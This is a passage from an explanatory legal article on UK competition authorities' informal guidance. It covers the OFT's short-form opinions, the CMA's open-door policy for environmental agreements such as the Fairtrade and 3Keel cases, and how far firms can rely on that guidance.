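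Under paragraph 6.5, the CMA could discuss a request with the other members of the European Competition Network, which links the EU's competition authorities. *Formalising The Familiar* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Britain left the network at the end of 2020 and that the authorities have since cooperated informally. On 19 October 2026, Britain and the EU published a new agreement on enforcement, but cooperation under it is voluntary, and it was not yet in force when the article appeared on 9 November.

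Firms had little warning that the procedure would end, although the CMA had always called it a trial and had named withdrawal as one possible result of a review. In January 2021, five months before the CMA ended the trial, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's newsletter *UK Competition* (2021) noted that the CMA still recognised its discretion to issue short-form opinions in its guidance on sustainability agreements.

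The OFT's 2004 guideline on other written opinions has also been withdrawn. According to the CMA's page for *Competition law modernisation*, this is because the EU regulation behind it no longer applies to Britain. A firm that wants an opinion outside the environmental field therefore has no published procedure to follow and no timetable to expect.

It can still respond to the CMA's general invitation of August 2025, and the list in paragraph 5.2 would be a sensible outline for its letter.

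## The short-form opinions issued, and why there are so few

The OFT published a short-form opinion for two grocery wholesalers in April 2010 and another for two associations of rural landowners in August 2012. Nobody has reported a third, and the CMA never issued one. Both opinions were favourable. The OFT thought the wholesalers' plan was unlikely to restrict competition, and that the landowners' plan would restrict it but might be lawful because of its benefits.

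### Two wholesalers buying together

In early 2010 businesses were telling the OFT that uncertainty about competition law had led some of them to abandon useful joint projects. The OFT's chairman repeated the complaint in a speech that March, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Shorter Process and Fair Process* (2010). The OFT started its trial of short-form opinions in April and announced the first one on the 27th, as the blog post *OFT's first competition advice* (2010) reported the same day.

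The request came from Makro, which ran cash-and-carry stores for members, and Palmer & Harvey, then the UK's largest independent wholesaler. The trade magazine Convenience Store put their combined UK turnover at £5 billion. Palmer & Harvey was traditionally stronger in supplying shops and Makro in supplying caterers.

Ostrovsky (2023) describes the plan in *United Kingdom National Report*. The companies would jointly own a service company, PalMak, which would negotiate discounts and promotional payments with suppliers they had both agreed on. At the start, several selected suppliers would give both companies the better of the two sets of terms they had been offering them. Outside PalMak, each company could still negotiate with suppliers independently and keep the results secret from the other.

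The OFT thought joint purchasing was unlikely to restrict competition by object unless it helped the buyers, or their suppliers, to run a cartel. It therefore had to consider the plan's likely effects, which depended mainly on whether the two companies had market power when they sold the goods on. Their combined share of sales to customers was below 10%, well within the 15% safe harbour for joint purchasing, and they were not close competitors. If they had raised their prices, their customers could have bought from someone else.

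The OFT cautioned that a small market share might be less reassuring if many wholesalers belonged to similar buying groups, because the groups together could weaken competition. It added in a footnote that buyers with power over their suppliers could cause harm even if they had no power over their own customers, because they might push prices so low that suppliers had less reason to invest or develop new products.

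### Shared costs and shared information

The companies also asked how much of their costs they could have in common, and how much information they could share, before competition was likely to suffer. Joint purchasing would affect roughly 45–55% of their total variable costs (those that rise with the amount sold). Having such a large proportion of costs in common could have helped each company predict the other's prices, as with the two bakers' shared bakehouse.

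This did not worry the OFT, because the companies had no power over their customers. Even if Makro could guess Palmer & Harvey's prices, the two could not have kept prices high while other wholesalers undercut them. The OFT also saw an advantage in sharing this kind of cost. If PalMak obtained a 4% discount on goods that made up half of a wholesaler's variable costs, the wholesaler's total variable costs would fall by 2%. It would then make more money on each extra sale, which would give it a reason to cut prices to win more sales.

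The 45–55% figure is therefore not a general limit. The OFT might have objected to it if the companies had supplied half the country's shops. The OFT also relied on the companies' own claim that they lacked market power. Its press release, *OFT issues competition advice under new process*, says the OFT did no market testing. It accepted the claim and so did not consider whether the plan could qualify for an exemption.

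The OFT did object to one part of the plan. PalMak would regularly calculate the payments due to each company, broken down by supplier. If a biscuit maker had agreed to pay back 5% of whatever the companies spent, and a statement showed £50,000 due to Makro, Palmer & Harvey could work out that Makro had bought £1 million of its biscuits. If the companies agreed to limit their sales, they could use such statements to check that neither was cheating.

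At the OFT's request, the companies agreed that an independent consultant would calculate the payments and combine them across all suppliers. Makro would then see a total from which it could not work out Palmer & Harvey's purchases of any one product. PalMak could still serve its purpose, because neither company needed the other's detailed figures to get a better price.

The OFT did not go as far as approving the new alliance, although Convenience Store reported that it had "approved" it. The OFT's director of competition policy, Jackie Holland, said that companies must still make sure for themselves that they comply with the law.

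The opinion remained useful for longer than the procedure did. Ostrovsky knew of only two occasions in 20 years on which a British authority had examined joint purchasing: this opinion and an investigation that the OFT closed without a decision. Linklaters' *UK buying groups get some pointers in the new Horizontal Guidance* calls the opinion dated, but also one of the few practical indications of how British authorities might approach the subject. Many of its conclusions reappear in the CMA's guidance of August 2023, so a firm that wants to buy jointly should start with the guidance and read the opinion as a worked example.

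### A recommended price for rural broadband

On 23 August 2012 the OFT issued an opinion to the National Farmers' Union (NFU) and the Country Land and Business Association (CLA). For each stretch of cable across farmland, broadband companies needed a wayleave, a landowner's permission to install and maintain the cable, usually in return for a fee. Negotiating with many landowners separately was delaying rural broadband projects.

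The NFU and CLA wanted to recommend a standard wayleave rate to their members. The Register's *OFT makes special exemption for bumpkins' wayleave charges* reports that the rate would have been lower than the commercial fees landowners were then receiving. The associations might instead have urged members to waive the fee in return for something such as a broadband connection. The plan mainly concerned backhaul, the cables that link a local network to the rest of the internet.

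Recommending a rate looked much riskier than joint purchasing. The OFT thought that a trade association which recommends fixed prices to its members is likely to break the law. Landowners are competitors when a broadband company can choose between two routes for its cable. If they follow the same recommendation, the company gains nothing by comparing them. Even a low recommended rate can have this effect, because some landowners might have accepted less. The association could also raise the rate later.

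Only nine months earlier, the OFT's *How competition law applies to co-operation between farming businesses* (2011) had put agreements to fix prices on a "black list" of things to avoid. In a footnote, the OFT added that an exemption was possible only in very limited circumstances. A cautious lawyer who had read that guide might well have told the NFU to drop the idea.

The OFT nevertheless thought the recommendation could meet the conditions for exemption. It might bring effective broadband to rural areas sooner, and this benefit could outweigh the loss of competition between landowners. *Short-form opinion on rural broadband wayleave rates*, a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith, stresses that the OFT was not clearing the plan. The associations still had to decide for themselves whether it met all four conditions in section 9.

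Some of those conditions look easier to meet than others. The broadband companies were the direct users of the land, and rural households would use it indirectly through their internet connections, so the people affected by the restriction also stood to gain from it. Members could presumably have ignored a recommendation and asked for a different fee, which would have left some competition between them. The associations would have found it harder to show that the restriction was indispensable. A standard contract with the price left blank might have saved some of the same time, so they would have needed evidence that negotiations over the fee caused much of the delay.

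The OFT had considered collective wayleave fees before, in its Cityhook investigation. Cityhook, a company with a new technique for bringing undersea cables ashore, had complained that an association of cable owners and operators was boycotting it. The OFT investigated the complaint, then extended the case to the fees that the association's members paid to land their cables. Ostrovsky reports that officials disagreed about whether the conduct was a restriction by object or should be judged by its effects. The OFT closed the case without a decision in June 2006 because it had other priorities.

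The cable owners in that case were buying access to land, while the NFU's members were selling it, so a decision would not have settled the later question. But it would have been one of very few British precedents on the subject. Without it, the NFU and CLA could argue more credibly that their question was unresolved.

Reed Smith notes that the OFT issued the broadband opinion 34 days after the formal request, so the request must have arrived on about 20 July. This was much faster than the OFT's target of two to three months. Reed Smith offers this speed as an answer to businesses and advisers who thought the process too slow, but it is only a partial answer because the 34 days exclude any discussions before the formal request.

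The associations said they were pleased but needed to study the opinion before commenting further. ISPreview, a broadband news site, reports that the associations produced example wayleave agreements with suggested payment rates. Its coverage expressed slight disappointment that these fell short of a single national agreement.

### How many opinions there have been

The OFT had issued two short-form opinions by the end of August 2012. It closed 19 months later, and none of the lawyers who have written about the procedure mentions a third. No short-form opinion by the CMA is known, and the CMA says it never received a qualifying application. That makes two in just over eleven years, from April 2010 to June 2021.

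The count excludes a longer Opinion on newspaper and magazine distribution, which the OFT gave under its general 2004 guideline before the trial began. Arnold & Porter described that Opinion as very detailed and expected the new ones to be considerably shorter. The short-form opinion for the wholesalers ran to 17 pages.

The CMA issued no short-form opinions, although its web page, below the withdrawal notice, still carries the old description of a trial available for a limited number of cases a year.

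Lawyers had expected many more. Arnold & Porter thought in May 2010 that the procedure would be popular and would probably become permanent. The firm was encouraged that the OFT had issued an opinion so quickly, because the European Commission had offered similar "guidance letters" since 2004 and had not yet issued any.

### Whether the conditions were too strict

By March 2012 the OFT had still issued only one opinion. In *Two Years of OFT Short-Form Opinions*, Harrison (2012), a lawyer at Sidley Austin, suspected that this was because the OFT's conditions were too restrictive. Firms could ask only about agreements they had not yet made, so they had to know their plans well in advance and be in no hurry to carry them out. They also had to let the OFT publish the details, which would alert suppliers and competitors.

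The two published opinions fit what he said about publicity. Suppliers would have learned of PalMak as soon as it tried to negotiate with them, and the NFU and CLA could hardly have recommended a rate to their members in secret. None of these parties lost much by publishing. In 2010, Arnold & Porter had predicted that the procedure would be popular for projects that did not need confidentiality. Neither opinion came from a firm with a secret product to protect, though two cases cannot prove that publicity put other firms off.

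Harrison also thought that firms risked being told in advance not to do something they might have defended successfully later. This seems right, at least for doubtful plans. A firm that has already been cooperating for two years may have figures showing that its customers benefited, while a firm that asks first has only predictions. The firm that asks may also receive a written warning. If it then goes ahead and a court finds that it broke the law, it will struggle to avoid a fine by arguing that the breach was innocent.

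It is hard to tell how often this deterred anyone. Firms whose early discussions with the OFT went badly could have dropped their requests, leaving the OFT with nothing to publish. Both published answers were favourable, but they are therefore weak evidence of how the OFT would have viewed other plans.

Harrison thought it odd that the OFT would not consider distribution agreements, which are much more common than agreements between competitors and raised plenty of open questions. That restriction may have been a mistake, but the CMA lifted it in 2014 and still received no suitable application in the next seven years.

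### Unsuitable requests, busy staff and private advice

The OFT's chief executive, John Fingleton, gave a different explanation in May 2011. He said there had been "some approaches" since the first opinion, but the team was still "awaiting a suitable second application". Harrison pointed out that "some" was vague, and asked why the OFT was so reluctant to give opinions when it had created the procedure to guide businesses.

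Fingleton's remark is broadly consistent with the complaint about strict conditions. An approach might have been unsuitable because the firm had already signed its agreement, refused publication, or asked something the guidance already answered, but the OFT did not say which. The CMA's 2021 explanation also omitted how many firms had approached it and which criteria they had failed to meet. If the OFT and CMA had published even a short list of rejected subjects, without names, firms would have had a better idea of what was worth asking.

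A shortage of staff better explains why the CMA gave up the procedure than why it was so little used. Harrison guessed that the OFT's staff were too busy with more pressing work. The OFT did choose its cases according to its general priorities, and the CMA mentioned its resources when it ended the trial. But Fingleton said that the team was waiting for a suitable request, which suggests it did not have too many, and the CMA said it never had to turn away a qualifying request for lack of staff.

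Firms may also have preferred private informal advice, which did not require them to publish their plans. This is plausible, but there is no public count of such advice, so nobody can check whether it reduced requests for short-form opinions.

### Whether the OFT wanted so few

A defender of the procedure could reply that the OFT deliberately kept the number low to protect self-assessment. A few published opinions on difficult questions might have helped many firms, but dozens would have taken up staff time and encouraged lawyers to ask for more.

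This is a good reason for not issuing fifty opinions a year, but it doesn't explain why the OFT issued only two in four years. The OFT promoted the procedure throughout. It told farm businesses in a November 2011 guide that they might be able to get an opinion, and it told public bodies the same in a guide that the CMA later took over. Harrison quotes the OFT's draft plan for 2012/13, which listed short-form opinions among the new methods that were "allowing us to achieve quicker outcomes", although the OFT had issued only one by then. If the OFT had been content with so few, it would have had little reason to advertise them, and Fingleton would not have said that his staff were waiting for another.

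The CMA was also hopeful in 2014, when it called the process a "valuable tool" and suggested the opinions might help develop competition policy. It said any review would consider whether the trial was achieving its objectives and using staff time efficiently, and a trial that produced no opinions was bound to do badly on both.

The limit may have reduced demand, which the OFT did not intend. In 2012, a firm's lawyers would have read that opinions were available in only a limited number of cases and seen that the OFT had published just one. They could reasonably have told their client that the chances of getting an opinion were poor and that preparing a request would be expensive. That August, Reed Smith called the opinions "currently under-used" and urged businesses to consider them, but by then the procedure already looked reserved for exceptional cases.

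## The open-door policy for environmental agreements and its published guidance

A little over two years after it ended short-form opinions, the CMA began to offer published advice again, but only on environmental agreements between competitors. It set out this open-door policy in its Green Agreements Guidance (CMA185) on 12 October 2023. By the end of January 2026 it had published four answers.

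Businesses found it hard to judge whether an environmental agreement would qualify for exemption under section 9, and this could put them off useful projects, according to the CMA's advice to the government, *Environmental sustainability and the UK competition and consumer regimes*. They had made much the same complaint to the OFT in 2010. The CMA consulted on a draft of its environmental guidance from 28 February to 11 April 2023. It then decided to publish this guidance separately from its general guidance on horizontal agreements, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

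### Which agreements qualify

An agreement qualifies if it has an environmental purpose, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions or improving water quality. It can have other aims too, but the CMA will not consider them under this policy. When it advised the Fairtrade Foundation, for example, the CMA did not consider non-environmental benefits to farmers.

The CMA gives special treatment to agreements that help limit climate change. Suppose the two bakeries agree to use only low-carbon ovens, which adds 5p to the price of a loaf. Under the usual test for exemption, they would have to show that the people who buy their bread get enough in return. If theirs is a climate change agreement, they can also count the climate benefits to every other consumer in the UK. Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* gives the CMA's reasons for this exception: the size of the risk from climate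 change, the degree of public concern and the country's binding commitments. The law firm adds that if both the environmental and the general guidance apply to an agreement, the parties can rely on whichever is more favourable.

### Making a request

The parties normally make the request and should already have assessed their own agreement, but a trade association or charity can make it for them. In spring 2024 the CMA published a submission guide, as the law firm DWF reported in *CMA publishes guide for businesses seeking informal guidance on environmental sustainability agreements* (2024). Firms don't have to use the guide.

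If the bakers wanted to share electric delivery vans, the CMA would want to know which environmental problem they were tackling, what would happen without the agreement, and why neither could solve the problem alone. They would describe what their customers care about and give rough market shares if they had them. They would also say whether the plan could limit prices, output, quality or innovation, including by weakening either baker's incentive to go beyond the agreed environmental goal. If they thought it might restrict competition, they would explain how it met the four conditions for exemption. The request would end with their questions.

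Someone who has never dealt with the CMA could handle most of the open-door process without a lawyer. The CMA is willing to talk before the parties submit anything, and it may comment on a draft. It does not guarantee that it will accept a request or meet the parties' deadline.

Using the open-door policy is easier than asking for a short-form opinion was. The bakers would not need a novel legal question or a signed joint statement of facts, and they could approach the CMA before they knew everyone who would take part. As with short-form opinions, the CMA does not verify what the parties tell it, though it also looks at public information. It publishes its answer after discussing confidentiality with the parties, and in the Fairtrade case it removed the retailers' names. The CMA may also conditionally promise not to fine the parties.

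### Fairtrade

The CMA (2023) published its first answer on 14 December 2023. The Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the Fairtrade mark in the UK, wanted grocery retailers to commit publicly to buying extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa for three to five years. The retailers would buy from selected farmers who sold little of their produce as Fairtrade. With more certain orders, the farmers could afford to invest in less damaging methods, such as replacing synthetic fertiliser.

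The retailers compete, and each would tell the others something about its future purchases by making a public commitment. This did not worry the CMA (2023). A retailer would reveal that it had joined and accepted the minimum commitment, but not how much it actually planned to buy. Each retailer would still set its own shop prices and choose its own range.

The plan was also small. It would cover less than 5% of UK coffee imports, less than 10% of cocoa and less than 15% of bananas, and Fairtrade expected to include only 2–3% of its producers of those crops. The remaining producers could still compete for most of the market. The CMA therefore looked at how much trade the agreement covered rather than at the retailers' combined share of grocery sales. Since the retailers included major chains, that share may well have exceeded 10%, the level below which agreements between competitors are usually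 safe.

The retailers would lose some freedom by committing to minimum volumes for several years. The CMA thought these terms were probably ancillary, because the farmers could not have had the security they needed without them.

Every retailer also had to pay at least the Fairtrade minimum price, plus a premium for a fund that farmers and workers spend as they choose. A competition lawyer would probably look first at a minimum price that applies to competing buyers. The CMA did not assess the minimum price because it was part of the existing Fairtrade system, not the new plan. It noted only that the market price was often higher.

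The CMA did not expect to take enforcement action, but its assurance would lapse if the plan grew to cover a material part of the market. Fairtrade already hoped to expand the plan if the first phase went well, so it could have needed to ask the CMA for new advice.

### WWF-UK and the builders' merchants

WWF-UK, an environmental charity, asked the CMA about a plan to cut emissions in supermarkets' supply chains. According to the CMA's *Informal guidance on WWF’s proposal* (2024), each participating retailer would require some of its suppliers to set net-zero targets in line with climate science. Together, those suppliers would have to be responsible for at least 80% of the retailer's supply-chain emissions, up from an existing target of 50%.

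A supplier that dislikes one supermarket's terms can usually try another, but that is much harder if the main supermarkets all demand the same thing. A small cheese maker, for example, might struggle to pay for measuring its emissions and setting a target. The CMA did not expect to take enforcement action, but it expected retailers to take suppliers' feedback into account. They were to return to the CMA if they received credible evidence of significant problems.

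WWF-UK approached the CMA while still developing the plan. By the time the CMA published its answer on 20 March 2024, WWF-UK had warned that parts of the plan might change or be replaced by other projects, for reasons unrelated to the advice.

The third answer went to the Builders Merchants Federation on 28 March 2025, as the law firm Macfarlanes reported in *Building a greener future*. It was the first given to a trade association.

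### 3Keel's scheme for farmland

The fourth case involved joint buying, joint selling and suggested prices. 3Keel, an environmental consultancy, had been running pilots of its Landscape Enterprise Networks since 2020. In these networks, organisations that depend on the same area of countryside jointly pay farmers to look after it. In the East of England, the funders included Anglian Water, Cereal Partners UK and West Northamptonshire Council. Better soil can help both a water company that wants clean rivers and a cereal maker that wants reliable harvests. Since 2021 the pilots had raised more than £21 million for over 350 farmers.

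3Keel asked the CMA (2026) about the processes it had designed to expand the scheme. Funders tell 3Keel which measures they want, such as planting cover crops or ploughing less. Intermediaries, such as grain merchants and river trusts, collect proposals from farmers and pass them to 3Keel, which scores them and matches them with funders. The funders then sign a contract for each project.

The new processes came into use in February 2025, after 3Keel had made its request. The CMA's answer is dated 21 January 2026, so 3Keel waited almost eleven months at least. The CMA still considered the scheme eligible because it had not begun when 3Keel asked. Under the rules for short-form opinions, the parties would have had to wait for the answer before going ahead.

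### Why the CMA would not clear the whole scheme

3Keel argued that its entire scheme was among the agreements that the CMA considers unlikely to break the law. In its view, jointly paying for healthier soil did not affect how two food companies competed for shoppers.

The CMA disagreed, because companies can compete on environmental performance. Some shoppers prefer to buy from a company that looks after the land, so a company may spend more on this to attract them. The CMA cited a web page for one of Nestlé's bottled waters, which described the company's environmental work and invited readers to sign up for marketing messages. This evidence was fairly modest, but it was a reasonable sign that Nestlé, one of 3Keel's main partners, used this work to attract customers. AI developers that advertise the safety of their models could face the same argument.

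3Keel also argued that none of the funders could do the work alone, which would generally have put their cooperation outside the prohibition. The CMA replied that it could not decide this for the scheme as a whole, because the answer depended on each funder's resources and on the project. A large food company could probably pay ten farms to plant cover crops on its own, but it might be unable to reduce flooding across a valley, which could involve hundreds of landowners.

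The CMA could not rely on small market shares either, because the participants would vary from project to project. The Act's exclusion for agreements about agricultural products did not help, since the funders were paying for environmental work, not crops. The CMA therefore left the parties to assess each project themselves and return if they were still unsure.

### Guide prices

The CMA looked most closely at 3Keel's guide prices, which were suggested prices for some of the measures. 3Keel based them on past prices in the scheme, government payments to farmers and advice on the cost of labour, fuel and other inputs. Farmers could charge more or less. 3Keel said that some farmers had previously asked for too little to carry out the work, and that guide prices made farmers less likely to discuss prices with each other.

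A suggested price can weaken competition even if nobody has to follow it. Suppose the guide price is £100 for a hectare of cover crops, and two neighbouring farmers could each do the work for £70. Without a guide price, one of them might offer £80 to make sure of getting the work. If each knows the other has seen the guide price, both may ask for £100, expecting the other to do the same. The funder then pays £20 more per hectare, even though the farmers have never spoken. Economists call such a price a focal point.

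The CMA would probably have treated an agreement among the farmers to use the guide prices as a restriction by object, but it found no sign of one. It distinguished the scheme from the 2012 rural broadband case, where landowners' own associations had recommended a rate and the recommendation counted in law as an agreement between competitors. 3Keel's guide prices were part of its separate contracts with individual farmers.

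A block exemption for vertical agreements might have covered those contracts, but it applies only if neither party's market share exceeds 30%. The CMA thought that 3Keel might have a larger share of the business of matching funders with farmers in some regions, so it considered how likely the guide prices were to become a focal point. Farmers made offers only once a year, which lowered the risk because a farmer who undercut the others would win work immediately and face no response until the next round. The risk was greater where farmers had similar costs or little experience of pricing the work. 3Keel also said it wanted farmers to take a more common approach to pricing, which the CMA thought was likely to increase the risk.

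The guide prices could still be lawful if a project would be impossible without them, or if they met the conditions for exemption. The CMA did not have enough information to decide whether they were necessary. 3Keel had not assessed them against the section 9 conditions, so the CMA did not consider exemption.

### The conditions and the result

The CMA was also concerned that 3Keel might favour funders that were its consultancy clients, perhaps by setting low guide prices for the measures they wanted or by giving them first choice of projects. It had no evidence that 3Keel had done so. It was more comfortable with the criteria for joining as a funder, such as a commitment of several years, which seemed reasonable because new funders were costly to bring in.

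The CMA said that it did not expect to take enforcement action against the framework of the scheme, provided that 3Keel met several conditions:

- It should apply the joining criteria fairly, without unreasonably excluding small businesses, and promote the scheme to farmers beyond its existing contacts.
- Before each yearly round, it should limit guide prices to projects that would be impossible without them, and consider giving a range instead of one figure.
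- It should make sure that farmers know they can depart from a guide price without being penalised.
- Neither 3Keel nor the intermediaries should tell farmers how often other farmers follow the guide prices, or whether particular farmers are likely to.
- It should adopt a policy on conflicts of interest and general rules for matching funders with proposals.

The condition limiting the use of guide prices is strict, because 3Keel would have to give them up wherever they were merely convenient.

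The CMA gave no assurance about the joint buying and selling, which were the purpose of the scheme, or about the information that funders would share. Anyone who signed a project contract could see who was funding each measure and at what price. Funders could not see the quantities that others bought, but they knew the total budget for the region. If two companies were funding £1 million of work, one that had contributed £600,000 could easily work out that the other had contributed £400,000. 3Keel accepted that this was possible in regions with few funders.

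The CMA advised 3Keel to tell each funder only what that funder needed to know about the others to understand its own purchase. It suggested combining or anonymising figures, or giving them to "clean teams" of employees who take no part in a company's daily commercial decisions. 3Keel could itself be liable if it passed competitively sensitive information between competitors.

### Whether the guidance has covered only easy cases

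Some lawyers doubted from the start that the policy would change much. Taylor, in *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far*, quoted a leading competition lawyer who thought the guidance "may not make much difference". After the builders' merchants case, Macfarlanes wrote that businesses might feel they were still waiting for guidance that "truly moves the dial". In *Narrowing the LENs*, the firm also called the 3Keel answer a missed opportunity.

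The Fairtrade case supports this criticism. The plan covered a small part of the market, the retailers still set their own prices, and the CMA did not examine the minimum price. A cautious lawyer could probably have approved the rest without asking the CMA. Even so, answering an easy question can be useful if firms are dropping harmless plans out of fear, which was the problem that led the CMA to write the guidance.

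The criticism of the CMA's answer to 3Keel is only partly fair. Macfarlanes concedes in its Mondaq article that the CMA could hardly assess joint purchases without knowing who was buying what. 3Keel might have got further if it had submitted one typical project, with named funders and their market shares, alongside the general framework. It could also have addressed the section 9 conditions, which the CMA's submission guide covers in detail. Macfarlanes hopes that 3Keel will return with a specific project, because the CMA would then have to show how it assesses joint selling and how much weight it gives to climate benefits.

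The published cases have nevertheless settled some points. Competitors can announce a shared minimum commitment to buy greener goods if the volumes are small and they keep their other plans to themselves. An independent organiser can suggest prices in some circumstances, but a trade association that does so runs a much greater risk of breaking competition law. The 3Keel case also showed that firms cannot assume an agreement is harmless just because it concerns the environment or the project sounds too big for one company.

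### Why there were more answers than short-form opinions

The CMA published four answers between October 2023 and January 2026, or nearly two a year. That is about three and a half times the rate of the OFT, which issued its two short-form opinions over four years.

The CMA had published two answers under the open-door policy by March 2024, according to Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance* (2024). The third took another year and the fourth a further ten months. The OFT's opinions had also slowed down after the first.

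Naming a subject probably helped, because the organiser of an environmental project could tell at once that the CMA wanted to hear from it, while a firm considering a short-form opinion had to work out whether its question was novel enough. The CMA launched the policy with a publicity campaign that included a video and a roadmap to help businesses judge the risk of their plans. The OFT had also promoted its opinions, but warned that it would take only a limited number of cases.

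How much the detailed guidance contributed is harder to judge. It gave firms examples to compare with their own plans, which makes it easier to write a short, precise request. It must also have answered some firms' questions so fully that they never needed to ask. The promise about fines, which short-form opinions did not include, may also have mattered. The CMA introduced all these together, so one cannot tell from four cases which made the difference.

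The four requests came from two charities, a trade association and a consultancy, for projects they were organising, and not from the competing companies themselves. Like the parties to the two short-form opinions, these organisers had no secret product to protect, and a published answer could help them recruit participants. The CMA has therefore made it easier for organisers to ask, but a company with a confidential plan must still accept publication if it wants a written answer under this policy.

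## How far the answer can be relied on

A favourable answer gives a firm some protection against the CMA, but much less against anyone else who objects to the agreement. The open-door policy is the only route for which the CMA has published a promise about fines.

### If the CMA changes its mind

In CMA27, the CMA said that a short-form opinion would not decide definitively whether an agreement breached the Chapter I prohibition, and would not bind the CMA if it later examined the same agreement. The CMA undertook only to "have regard" to the opinion.

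Suppose the CMA had told the two bakers that their baking program looked harmless, then opened a case against them. It would have had to consider its own opinion and presumably explain why it now disagreed, but it could still have tried to fine them. The bakers' best defence would have been that they had not infringed the prohibition intentionally or negligently, since the CMA itself had seen no problem. That is a respectable argument, but they would not have needed it if the CMA had promised not to fine them.

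Private informal advice has no published terms. Its value depends on what officials said and whether the firm can prove it. After a telephone call, a sensible firm would email the CMA a short record of the plan it described and the answer it received.

### The promise on fines

Under its open-door policy, the CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against an agreement if the parties discussed it with the CMA beforehand and either the CMA raised no concerns or the parties dealt with those it raised. If the CMA later investigates anyway and finds an infringement, it will not fine them. *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (Dolmans, Holland and colleagues, 2023) adds that the CMA will not seek to disqualify their directors either. The promise covers only environmental agreements. Freshfields' *Antitrust & ESG* (2023) points out that even an agreement about living wages or animal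 welfare falls outside it.

The statement about enforcement is a prediction, and the CMA seems to have worded it carefully. In its *Draft Sustainability Guidance document* of February 2023, the CMA wrote that it "will not take enforcement action" against agreements that clearly matched its examples. By October it said only that it "does not expect to" do so. It kept the firmer wording for fines, and told WWF-UK that it "would not issue fines" against the charity or the supermarkets.

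A firm could therefore avoid a fine but still face an infringement decision, which could be expensive. Once the time for appeals has passed, the decision binds the courts in later damages claims, so customers no longer have to prove that the firm broke the law, only what the infringement cost them.

The promise on fines also applies only if the parties have not withheld information that would have made a material difference to the CMA's assessment. In its letter to Fairtrade, the CMA applied this condition to the charity and the retailers together, so all of them could have lost their protection if one retailer had withheld such information. In the WWF-UK letter, the CMA mentioned only information withheld by WWF-UK. A company that joins a group request should check which version of the condition applies, because its protection may depend on its competitors' honesty.

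The parties must also take reasonable steps to keep the agreement under review. If the basis for the answer no longer holds, they have to reassess the agreement and, if necessary, agree changes with the CMA. The CMA told WWF-UK that if the parties fail to make those changes, it may withdraw the protection from fines "from that point forward". It added in a footnote that the duty to review would not expose the retailers to fines for anything they did before they learned of the new information.

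Suppose a supermarket learns in March that the scheme is driving small cheese makers out of business, and by September the parties have still not made the changes the CMA wants. The CMA could fine the supermarket for its conduct after September, but not for its conduct before March. It is less clear whether the CMA could fine it for the months in between, so the supermarket would be wise to contact the CMA in March.

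### When a court would hold the CMA to its promise

If the CMA broke its promise, the firm could rely on a doctrine of English public law called legitimate expectation. A court can stop a public body from breaking a clear promise if doing so would be so unfair that it amounts to an abuse of power. In the 1999 Coughlan case, for example, a health authority had promised a small group of severely disabled people that they could live in a home for life, and the Court of Appeal prevented it from closing the home. A public body may still break a promise if the court decides that it has a public reason strong enough to justify the unfairness.

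The leading case on informal advice concerned tax. In 1989 a group of underwriting agents argued unsuccessfully that the Inland Revenue had gone back on its earlier answers about index-linked bonds. Lord Justice Bingham said that a taxpayer who wanted to rely on such an answer had to give full details of the transaction, make clear that he wanted a considered ruling, and explain how he meant to use it. The answer also had to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

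The CMA's promise not to fine comes closest to meeting that test. The promise is clear and made to named parties, who may spend a lot of money because of it. The Competition Act allows but does not require the CMA to impose fines, so the CMA can make this promise without giving up a legal duty. A firm that met all the promise's conditions and was fined anyway would have a strong case. It could ask the High Court to review the CMA's decision, or rely on the promise in an appeal against the fine to the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

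A firm could rely much less on the CMA's statement that it does not expect to take enforcement action, because that statement is openly a forecast. A short-form opinion would have been weaker still. Its recipient could probably have required the CMA to take the opinion into account, as CMA27 promised, but not to follow it. In principle, private advice could create a legitimate expectation, but the firm would need a definite assurance from someone with authority to give it. An official's remark by phone that a plan "sounds fine" would not be enough.

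The claim would normally fail if the firm gave the CMA incomplete facts, even by mistake, because the CMA would have given its promise about a different agreement from the one the firm made. A firm that forgot to mention that its sales managers would attend the joint meetings might not be accused of withholding information, but it would still struggle to argue that the CMA had approved those meetings. The same problem arises if the firm later changes its plans.

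Firms may learn a lot about the CMA's thinking from a published answer about someone else's scheme, but the promise in it applies only to the parties who received it. During a tobacco investigation, the OFT mistakenly assured one retailer that it would benefit if other firms appealed successfully. They did, and the OFT repaid the retailer's fine. Gallaher and Somerfield, which had received no such assurance, asked for the same treatment, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2018.

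### Sector regulators

The CMA's answer does not bind the eight sector regulators. Under the open-door policy, the CMA consults the relevant regulator before it answers, and Freshfields expects the regulators to take the environmental guidance into account in their own cases. The consultation gives the parties practical but not legal reassurance, since a regulator would look foolish if it fined them for a plan it had already commented on.

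Regulators must also have regard to the CMA's penalty guidance when they set a fine. This helps keep fines consistent but does not make the CMA's promise binding on anyone else. A firm in a regulated sector would do better to ask the regulator for its own written statement, like the one two financial regulators made in January 2026 about the access fee for recurring payments.

### Customers and competitors who sue

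Private claimants are probably the greatest remaining risk. Their right to damages comes from the Act, so the CMA cannot waive it. They do not have to show that the firm was careless or dishonest. A firm that followed the CMA's advice in good faith may still have to pay damages if the Tribunal or the High Court decides that the agreement was unlawful.

The courts may well reach a different answer because they require more proof. The CMA told WWF-UK that there were "credible reasons to believe" its plan could meet the conditions for exemption. It admitted it had too little information to rule out some harm to competition, and it had not asked suppliers for their views. In court, the supermarkets would have had to prove the benefits with evidence that the suppliers' lawyers could challenge.

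A court might also reject the CMA's special treatment of climate change agreements, which counts benefits to people who don't buy the product. In its 2020 judgment on payment card fees, the Supreme Court held that benefits to one group of consumers could not make up for harm to another. The CMA argued in its draft guidance that climate change is different, because the people who benefit include those who pay more. It added that "in any event" it would not prioritise action against agreements that met its test. That assurance covers only action by the CMA, so a claimant could still win against such an agreement if a court rejected the CMA's reading.

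Clifford Chance (2023) raised this problem during the consultation and wanted the CMA to ask the government to clarify the law. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, linked the risk of private claims, including class actions, to the lack of direct government measures. That seems right, because if ministers excluded a kind of agreement from the prohibition, customers would have no breach to sue over.

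According to Pinsent Masons' *CMA guidance to help businesses collaborate on environmental sustainability*, the CMA may help by seeking to intervene in a private case about an agreement on which it gave informal guidance. It has not promised to do so. If it did intervene, the judges would take its views seriously but would not have to agree with them.

### The answer as evidence

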